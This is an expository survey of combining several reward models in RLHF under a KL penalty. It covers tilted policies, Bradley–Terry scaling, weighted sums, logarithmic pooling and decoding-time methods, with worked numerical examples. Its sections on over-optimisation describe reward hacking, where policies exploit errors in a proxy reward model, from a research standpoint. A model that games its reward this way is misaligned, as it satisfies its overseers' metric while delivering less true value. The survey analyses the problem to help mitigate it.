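# Combining several rewards under a KL penalty: weighted sums, welfare functions and target sets in policy optimisation

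## The setting: several rewards, one policy and a reference model

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on judgements about its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers often need more than one score, because they want an assistant to be both helpful and harmless, and because users disagree about what a good answer is. They can combine the scores by maximising a weighted sum, maximising a welfare function (a formula that can reward balance among the scores), or minimising the distance to a set of results that count as good enough. They usually also add a penalty that keeps the model close to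 its starting point, which changes what each method achieves.

### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A prompt x is the text that a model receives, which may include earlier turns of a conversation. A response y is the text that the model returns. A policy π is the model viewed as a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that gives each response a number, with higher numbers for better responses.

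*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of responses from the fine-tuned model, human labellers mark the better response in each pair, and developers train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's expected reward. The fine-tuned model is kept fixed as the reference policy, π_ref, and the new policy should not move too far from it.

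Labellers supply choices and the algorithm needs numbers, so the pipeline has to assume some link between the two. The common assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that training a reward model under this assumption is logistic regression on reward differences. The algorithm adjusts r to maximise the probability of the labellers' choices.

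The formula depends only on differences in reward, so comparisons fix a reward r(x, y) only up to a constant for each prompt. If we add a number c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, it cancels in r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and every predicted comparison stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards which differ by such a constant lead to the same optimal policy, so the constant is harmless when there is only one reward. It can matter when there are several. Suppose a developer wants to improve whichever is lower, helpfulness or harmlessness. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score may change which one is lower without changing the probability of any labeller's choice. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) makes the levels comparable by requiring every reward to average the same constant under some known base policy, but this is a convention that comparisons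 alone cannot determine.

The formula does, by contrast, fix the size of the unit, because a reward difference of 1 always means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. The unit therefore reflects how reliably labellers tell two responses apart on a criterion, which need not match how much the criterion matters to anyone.

### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

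KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

As an example, a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368. It would be 0 if the policy had not moved, and ln 2, or 0.693, if all the probability had gone to one response. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 instead of 0.368, which is one reason the divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The divergence is infinite if the trained policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference, so in effect the trained policy can never use such a response.

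Developers subtract this quantity from the expected reward, multiplied by a strength β:

maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

averaged over prompts. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small β lets it chase reward. The policy that maximises this expression is a reweighted copy of the reference, the tilted policy. Notation varies here, and it is easy to trip over. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, multiply the divergence by 1/β, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.

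Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained only on responses like those the reference policy produces, so its scores become unreliable elsewhere. Without a penalty, the policy may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Zhao adds that such answers may score well only because they exploit errors in the reward model. According to the current text of the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use such a penalty. However, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples of developers who left it out.

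### From one number to a vector

Now let there be m reward models r₁, …, r_m. The reward vector of a policy is the list of its expected rewards,

R(π) = (E_π[r₁], …, E_π[r_m]),

and the regularised reward vector, written S(π), is the same list with β KL(π‖π_ref) subtracted from every entry. Xiong and Singh use this form. So do Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, a method for training one model to serve many trade-offs, and *Beyond Compromise* (2026) sets up its training objective in the same way. Since every entry loses the same amount, the penalty never alters the gap between two entries of one policy. It can still alter how two policies compare, because they may lie at different distances from the reference.

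With one reward, any two policies can be ranked or tied, but with several rewards, policies are only partially ordered. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every entry of the reward vector and strictly better in at least one. A policy with the vector (0.7, 0.2) therefore dominates one with (0.6, 0.2). Neither of the policies with (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6) dominates the other, because the first is better on the first entry and worse on the second. The Pareto front is the set of attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates, so no entry of a vector on the front can be raised without lowering another.

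Dominance rules out the clearly inferior policies but does not choose among those on the front. Picking one requires more information, usually in the form of a scalarisation, which is a function that turns the reward vector into one number. The simplest is the weighted sum α₁R₁ + … + α_mR_m, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Equal weights give policies with reward vectors (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6) the same score, 0.45. With a weight of 3/4 on the first reward, the first policy scores higher, 0.575 to 0.375, and with a weight of 1/4 the second does, 0.525 to 0.325.

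Under the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If that is right, one can always choose the scalarisation first and then ignore the reward vector. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) give a largely practical reply in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. They argue that people find it hard to state weights in advance, because doing so means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, and much easier to choose among real alternatives laid out for them.

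Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe a common practice in which an engineer guesses at a combined reward, trains, looks at the behaviour, and adjusts the reward until the result seems acceptable. The engineer has to guess both what the affected people want and what the weights will do, since doubling a weight does not generally double the result. They argue that engineers should not bear this responsibility for decisions of any importance. Their examples are water reservoirs and wind farms, but the criticism applies to language models with little change. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) likewise recommends benchmarks that report every objective separately, so that any combining is done openly.

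One response is to let the user set the weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a single model that takes the weights from the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". The developers still choose the objectives and their reward models.

### Criteria or people

In much of the work on language models, the entries of the vector are criteria, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These conflict in practice. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and both together, and found that the combined models often did worse than the specialised ones. Neurons that promoted one behaviour often suppressed the other.

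Labelling each criterion separately can also make the data cleaner. Zhong and colleagues point out that two labellers may agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer, yet disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the criteria differently. A single overall label mixes those personal weights into the data. Separate labels avoid this and leave the choice of weights open.

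The entries can also represent people or groups, with r_i(x, y) measuring how much group i values a response. Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators disagree about values, fitting one reward to all their comparisons is not just estimation, because it also settles the disagreement in a way that the training objective hides. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers to state whether the judgements of a whole population, a country or a subgroup define success.

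Xiong and Singh treat several groups with one reward each as a special case of several criteria, which is mathematically correct. They also combine the two by letting each group set its own weights on a shared list of criteria. But the two kinds of weight mean different things. A weight on harmlessness is a judgement of how important it is, which one person could hold consistently, while a weight on a group is its share of influence over a model that other people must use too.

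### Three responses

A small example shows most of the difficulties. It has one prompt, three possible responses and two rewards. Response A has rewards (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (0.4, 0.4). The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. The table compares four policies, with β = 0.1 in the last column.

| Policy | Reward vector R | KL from the reference | Regularised vector S |
|---|---|---|---|
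| Reference (1/3 each) | (0.467, 0.467) | 0 | (0.467, 0.467) |
| Always A | (1, 0) | 1.099 | (0.890, −0.110) |
| Even mix of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.405 | (0.459, 0.459) |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.099 | (0.290, 0.290) |

The even mix of A and B dominates C, with an expected score of 0.5 on each reward compared with 0.4 for C. No policy that gives C any probability is on the Pareto front of the unpenalised vectors, because the two expected rewards add up to 1 when C is never used and any probability on C lowers that total. Yet C is the only response that scores above zero on both rewards, and every response drawn from the even mix scores zero on one of them.

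How bad that is depends on what the entries stand for. If they are helpfulness and harmlessness, and the prompt is a risky medical question, then A is a complete but dangerous answer, B is a safe refusal, and C is a cautious partial answer. The even mix gives dangerous advice half the time, and its refusals do nothing for the people who received that advice. If the entries are instead two groups of users with different tastes in poetry, the even mix gives each group its favourite half the time. Many people would think taking turns like this is fairer than a poem that nobody likes much.

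Roijers and colleagues used an early version of this example, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), to show that it matters whether rewards are averaged before or after they are combined. They combine the two rewards by multiplying them. With the numbers above, averaging first gives the even mix 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and C only 0.16. Multiplying first, for each response, gives the mix 0 and leaves C at 0.16. They suggest averaging first when the same user draws on the policy many times and the rewards accumulate, and scoring each outcome first when every episode concerns a different person. Their example is a treatment policy that gives one patient full relief with severe side effects and the next patient no relief and no side effects. On average it may look excellent, though no patient would want it. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) draws the same distinction, and connects scoring each outcome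 first with concerns such as risk and fairness. A language model serves both repeat users and one-off users, so neither order is right for all of its uses. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, which is part of its appeal, but this also means that a weighted sum cannot take into account that every response in the mix scores zero on one of the rewards.

The last column of the table shows that the penalty can reverse which policy dominates. Without a penalty, the even mix dominates the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the reference dominates the even mix, because the mix is penalised for dropping C and the reference incurs no penalty. The switch comes at a β of about 0.08. No policy on the unpenalised front would give response C, but C still affects the comparison because the reference policy includes it. So what determines the trade-off between the two rewards: the chosen weights,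 the formula that combines the rewards, the standard for what is good enough, or the model that training started from? And how much of that influence remains once the penalty is subtracted?

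## What the KL penalty does to a single reward

When there is only one reward, any compromise in the trained policy comes from the KL penalty. The best policy then has an exact formula, which the theory for several rewards builds on.

### Deriving the tilted policy

Fix one prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. The tilted policy π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

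π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = E_ref[exp(r/β)].

To show that no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z.

Now substitute this for r in the training objective. The term β ln Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the expectation, and the two terms containing π_ref cancel:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β ln Z + β E_π[ln(π*/π_ref)] − β E_π[ln(π/π_ref)] = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

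A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π*, where its value is β ln Z = β ln E_ref[exp(r/β)]. Every other policy falls short of this value by β KL(π‖π*). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses the identity to measure how far a policy trained on an estimated reward falls below the best one.

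In the example with three responses, the first reward is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3. The table shows the tilted policy for three values of β.

| β | A | B | C | Expected first reward | KL from the reference | Optimal value β ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 1.081 | 0.890 |
| 0.5 | 0.696 | 0.094 | 0.210 | 0.780 | 0.296 | 0.632 |
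| 2 | 0.426 | 0.258 | 0.316 | 0.552 | 0.021 | 0.509 |

At β = 0.1 the policy almost always answers A. At β = 0.5 it answers A about 70% of the time. Always answering A would then score 1 − 0.5 × 1.099 = 0.451, which is less than the unchanged reference's 0.467. The optimal value approaches the highest reward, 1, as β goes to 0, and the reference's average reward, 0.467, as β grows.

### The role of β

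The constant Z cancels when we compare two responses:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

Each increase of β in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e, about 2.7. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β. Whether a β of 0.1 is a strong or weak penalty depends on the scale of the reward.

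A Bradley–Terry reward has a fixed scale because the labellers' odds of preferring A to B equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). At β = 1, training multiplies the reference's odds by the labellers' odds, so if 73% of labellers prefer A and the reference is indifferent, the policy gives A 73% of the probability that the two responses share. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the reference's odds by the tenth power of the labellers' odds, which is about 22,000 here, so the policy gives A almost all of that shared probability.

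The last term in the equation for r(y) above is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train a policy directly on labellers' choices, with β ln(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model.

### Two other readings of the objective

Since β ln Z does not depend on π, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. The analogy is exact if β = 1 and r(y) is the log probability that text y is inoffensive. The tilted policy is then the reference conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This conditioning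 triples the probability of a text with a 90% chance of being inoffensive relative to one with a 30% chance. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to whole sequences of states that an AI agent passes through, keeping β explicit.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty does more than compensate for bad reward models, because without it the policy would collapse onto the highest-scoring text even if the reward were perfect. They also separate choosing a target distribution from training a model to reach it. A real model can represent only some distributions, and π* may not be among them, so a disappointing policy may come from a badly chosen target or from training that failed to reach a good one. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how large β should be.

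The other reading replaces the penalty with a constraint, maximising E_π[r] subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the solution is again a tilted policy, with K determining the strength of the tilt. β is then the multiplier on the constraint, so at the optimum a small increase in K raises the expected reward by about β times that increase. In the example, K = 0.296 gives the β = 0.5 policy, and adding 0.01 to K raises the expected reward by about 0.005. Increasing K beyond ln 3, or 1.099, has no further effect, because the policy can already answer A every time.

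If the KL limit applies to the average divergence across prompts, the same β applies to every prompt, and the policy tends to diverge more from the reference on prompts whose responses differ more in reward. If each prompt has its own limit, each also has its own β.

Both readings measure distance between probability distributions, not between reward vectors, so a policy can change nearly all its answers while its reward vector barely changes. For example, always answering A and always answering C both have a KL divergence of 1.099 from the reference, but their reward vectors, (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), are at Euclidean distances of 0.71 and 0.09 from the reference's (0.467, 0.467).

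### Missing responses and wrong rewards

The penalty excludes responses that have zero probability under the reference, and it also limits how common rare responses can become. Kang's bound implies that, if rewards range from 0 to 1, tilting can change a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 7.4, so an excellent answer that the reference gives once in a million samples will appear at most 7.4 times in a million.

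The same bound works in the other direction, so a terrible answer keeps at least 1/7.4 of its probability. Training may lower that probability less than the formula predicts. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that standard algorithms directly lower the probability of a bad output only when the model samples it, which becomes rarer as training succeeds. In a toy experiment with a small language model and two-token outputs, standard methods quickly cut the probability of offensive outputs and then made little further progress. A method that deliberately searched for such outputs pushed the probability much lower at almost the same average reward, which matters because even a failure rate of one in a million produces thousands of failures over billions of queries.

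A wrong reward is the more serious problem. Suppose the learned reward, or proxy, equals the true reward plus an error. Then exp(r/β) splits into a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error, and the policy is tilted towards both. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three responses, which the reference gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare third response and 0 for the others. The proxy rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and tilting gives:

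| β | KL from the reference | Probability of the third response | Expected proxy reward | Expected true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.02 | 0.454 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.495 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.525 | 0.818 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.559 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 3.05 | 0.86 | 0.626 | 0.471 |

At first the policy mostly shifts probability from the second response to the better first one, and true quality rises. Later it shifts probability to the third, and true quality falls below its starting value. This is reward over-optimisation, one form of reward hacking. The penalty can stop the policy near the best row, but only if someone knows which row that is. Developers see the proxy column, which increases with every row and so doesn't show where true quality peaks.

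Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty gives no protection when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true value than the reference. For example, moving 1% of the probability to a response that the reference gives once in a billion times adds only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly scores that response at 1,000, the expected proxy reward rises by 10. With heavy tails, E_ref[exp(r/β)] is infinite and the tilted policy does not exist. When Kwa and colleagues measured actual reward models, the errors looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. Quality can also collapse when the tails are light. In the table above, it does so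 even though every reward is below 1, because the error favours a bad response.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

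The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves followed

- d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling,
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

They fitted the best-of-N formula to runs with N up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it correctly predicted a run with N = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10). Larger proxies and more comparisons both improved the gold score. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain why the gold score eventually falls, because they would only slow its rise.

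Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early. This fits the budget reading, in which β selects a point on the curve without moving it. They caution that the finding may depend on their training settings.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the pattern is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

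In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the useful amount of divergence depends on the amount of preference data. With M comparisons and a KL budget K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K). The intuition for both terms is easiest to see when rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Tilting then raises the average by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), and eliminating β gives a gain of σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M independent normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the average.

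The useful budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 units of divergence, up to a constant factor, and doubling a large budget requires roughly squaring the data. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent. This is false for language, where a reward model can generalise from one answer to similar ones. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

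### The limit on reward for a given divergence

Over-optimisation concerns the gap between proxy and true reward. A separate matter is how efficiently an algorithm turns divergence into whichever reward it is given. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact limit. Averaging the equation for r(y) under π* and under π_ref, and subtracting, gives

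E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β [ KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) ].

In the example at β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.296 and 0.330. Half their sum is 0.313, which equals the rise from 0.467 to 0.780.

They also rewrite the gain as a covariance under the reference, so that developers can estimate it from samples before any training. The same formula covers a reward that plays no part in the training. If r′ is such a reward, tilting towards r changes its average by

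Cov_ref( r′, exp(r/β)/Z ).

A second reward therefore rises or falls depending on how it varies with the first across the reference model's responses. In the example, tilting towards the first reward at β = 0.5 lowers the second from 0.467 to 0.178, because the response that scores highest on the first scores zero on the second.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that when the reward is a flawed proxy, its error enters the loss through exp(error/β), so weakening the penalty magnifies errors exponentially. Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent, but the average retains any mistake the models share.

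They then compared algorithms with the limit on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering harmful prompts safely. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every divergence. DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings. Gao and colleagues had already noted that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N, and that a policy can change in ways that don't affect reward. The comparison used the same reward for training and scoring, so it measures efficiency and provides little evidence about whether users would prefer the results. Best-of-N also takes a lot of compute, needing almost 10,000 samples per prompt to approach the limit at the high end.

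### Why best-of-N comes so close

When no two responses tie, best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N from the reference. Ties make the divergence smaller. In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.80, C with 0.19 and B with 0.01. Its expected reward is 0.876 and its divergence is 0.555. A tilted policy with the same divergence has an expected reward of 0.884.

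The two differ because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the responses, while tilting also uses the gaps between their rewards. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that for single-step outputs with no ties, the two coincide exactly when the shortfall below the maximum reward follows an exponential distribution. For long outputs they converge more generally. Yang and colleagues proved this for models that choose every token independently, and Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended it to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both proofs assume that the reward is a sum of local contributions, which would not hold for a reward such as the correctness of an argument. Yang and colleagues also show, without these assumptions, that any method within the budget whose reward is within ε of the optimum has a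 KL divergence of at most ε/β from the tilted policy, so efficient methods end up with nearly the same policy.

Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on how one measures true quality. Earlier work found it suboptimal for expected true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that with a well-chosen N it is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons in which its response beats one from the reference. They argue that win rate is the more natural measure when the only evidence is comparisons, because nobody observes the numerical reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues object that a response that opens with a refusal and then gives malicious instructions may beat one that gives them outright, although both are unacceptable. On either measure, too large an N leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block propose a regularised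 version and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows.

### Replacing KL with another divergence

KL is one of a family of f-divergences, each defined by a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[ f(π/π_ref) ].

Choosing f(t) = t ln t gives the usual penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimal policy for a general f, provided that its derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at zero:

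π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ),

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum is still a reweighted reference, but the weight is generally no longer an exponential of the reward. With the KL divergence reversed, KL(π_ref‖π), the weight is β/(λ − r(y)), which penalises the policy heavily for abandoning anything the reference does. At β = 0.1 in the example, response B then keeps a probability of 0.032, compared with 0.00005 under the usual penalty.

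Other penalties are designed to limit over-optimisation. Adding a chi-squared term, (t − 1)², to t ln t penalises large increases in probability much more heavily, so the weight on a high-scoring response eventually grows only linearly with its reward. This limits how much a policy can raise the probability of a rare response that was scored too high by mistake. The term does not distinguish mistaken high scores from accurate ones, so it also holds back rare responses that deserve their scores. For best-of-N sampling, Sriraman and Block prove that a chi-squared variant can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their own regularised version.

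## Weighted sums of rewards and products of policies

The standard way to train on several rewards is to add them up. Developers choose weights α₁, …, α_m and maximise

E_π[α₁r₁ + … + α_m r_m] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The weighted sum is itself a single reward, so the optimum is the tilted policy for Σ α_i r_i. Developers can reach it by running ordinary reinforcement learning on the sum, an approach called multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). Each new choice of weights needs a new training run, but there is a shortcut if a separate policy for each reward already exists.

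### The product identity

Suppose each separate policy started from the same reference, with the same β, and training reached the optimum:

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i.

Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

Π_i π_i(y)^α_i = π_ref(y)^(Σα_i) · exp( Σ_i α_i r_i(y)/β ) / Π_i Z_i^α_i.

If the weights sum to one, the first factor on the right is just π_ref(y). The denominator is the same for every response. The right-hand side is therefore the tilted policy for the weighted sum, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

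π*(y) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^α_i.

Statisticians who combine the forecasts of several experts call this logarithmic pooling, because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Linear pooling averages the probabilities themselves, which amounts to picking one of the policies at random for each response.

The two kinds of pooling give very different results in the three-response example. The table uses β = 0.1 and equal weights, and its last column shows the quantity that training maximises.

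| Policy | A | B | C | Weighted reward | KL from the reference | Weighted reward − β KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0 | 0.467 |
| π₁, trained on the first reward | 0.997 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.500 | 1.081 | 0.392 |
| π₂, trained on the second reward | 0.00005 | 0.997 | 0.0025 | 0.500 | 1.081 | 0.392 |
| Average of π₁ and π₂ | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.0025 | 0.500 | 0.390 | 0.461 |
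| Normalised product | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.484 | 0.081 | 0.476 |

The average scores worse than the untrained reference. It earns slightly more reward than the product, but it pays for having almost eliminated C.

The difference is clear from comparing A with C. The odds of A over C are e⁶, about 403 to 1, under π₁ and e⁻⁴, about 1 to 55, under π₂. The product takes the geometric mean of these odds, which is e, or about 2.7 to 1. This matches the weighted rewards, since A's 0.5 exceeds C's 0.4 by one β. In the average, a response stays common if either policy gives it a high probability, however rare it is under the other. In the product, A's near-absence under π₂ counts against its near-certainty under π₁, while C is uncommon under both policies but never extremely rare.

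The product can favour a response that both policies rarely give. If C scored 0.6 on both rewards instead of 0.4, each separate policy would still give it less than 2% of the time, but the product would give it 58%.

### Weights, penalties and units

When the weights do not sum to one, the reference has to make up the difference. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give the general form:

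π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − Σα_i) · Π_i π_i(y)^α_i.

With weights of 1 and 1, the exponent on the reference is −1. Without that factor, the reference would count twice, and a response a thousand times rarer than another under the reference would start out a million times rarer. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. In the example, weights of 1 and 1 lower C from 0.155 to 0.063.

Suppose developers trained each policy with its own penalty β_i. The product of the policies, with weights that sum to one, is then proportional to π_ref exp(Σ α_i r_i/β_i), so objective i counts in proportion to α_i/β_i. If β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.2, equal weights act like weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and the product gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.82, 0.07 and 0.11. To correct for this, one can use α_iβ_i/β as the exponent on π_i, where β is the intended common penalty, and adjust the exponent on the reference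 to match. This requires knowing the penalties, which people who download two finished models often don't.

Rescaling a reward does the same thing. If the second reward runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, equal weights act like weights of 1/11 and 10/11, and the combined policy almost always answers B. Adding a constant to a reward does not change the policy, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are normalised.

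The problem of scale remains even when all the rewards come from comparisons, because the unit of a Bradley–Terry reward depends on how consistently labellers choose. If 95% of labellers agree on which of two answers is safer and 73% agree on which is more helpful, equal weights make the difference in safety count about three times as much as the difference in helpfulness.

Some training methods discard the scale of the reward. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within a prompt, and that DPO, when a reward ranks the pairs, uses only which response won. Policies trained this way move about equally far from the reference whatever the size of the reward. A product of such policies then stays closer to the reference than a policy trained on the combined reward, because changes that have little in common partly cancel when averaged. Hamidieh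 and colleagues compensate by scaling up the combined change, by a factor of √2 for two uncorrelated changes of equal size and equal weights.

### Multi-objective decoding

A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the identity at each token. Its method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), runs all the specialised models on the text so far, raises their next-token probabilities to the powers α_i, multiplies them and picks the token with the highest result. This is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the models' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Users can change the weights with every request without training a new model, but every specialised model has to run for every token.

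The identity holds for whole responses, and applying it token by token is only an approximation. Suppose that A and B open with the same word and C opens with a different one. Both π₁ and π₂ give the shared opening a probability of 0.9975, since each almost always answers A or B. Because they agree at the first token, multiplying their probabilities there leaves C at 0.0025. They disagree only at the second token, when C can no longer be chosen. Token-by-token sampling therefore gives C the same probability as averaging the two policies would, whereas the product over whole responses gives it 0.155.

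A method that looks ahead can avoid this. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a scorer to estimate the expected reward if the reference model finishes a partial response. They then tilt each next-token probability by the exponential of that estimate. To combine several rewards, they combine the corresponding scorers. In the example, the opening that A and B share has an expected weighted reward of 0.5 and C's opening has 0.4, which gives C exactly its optimal probability of 0.155. The match is exact because A and B have the same weighted reward. In general, the optimum for whole responses depends on the average of exp(r/β) over the possible continuations, so it favours an opening with a few excellent continuations more than the average reward does. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than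 the usual one.

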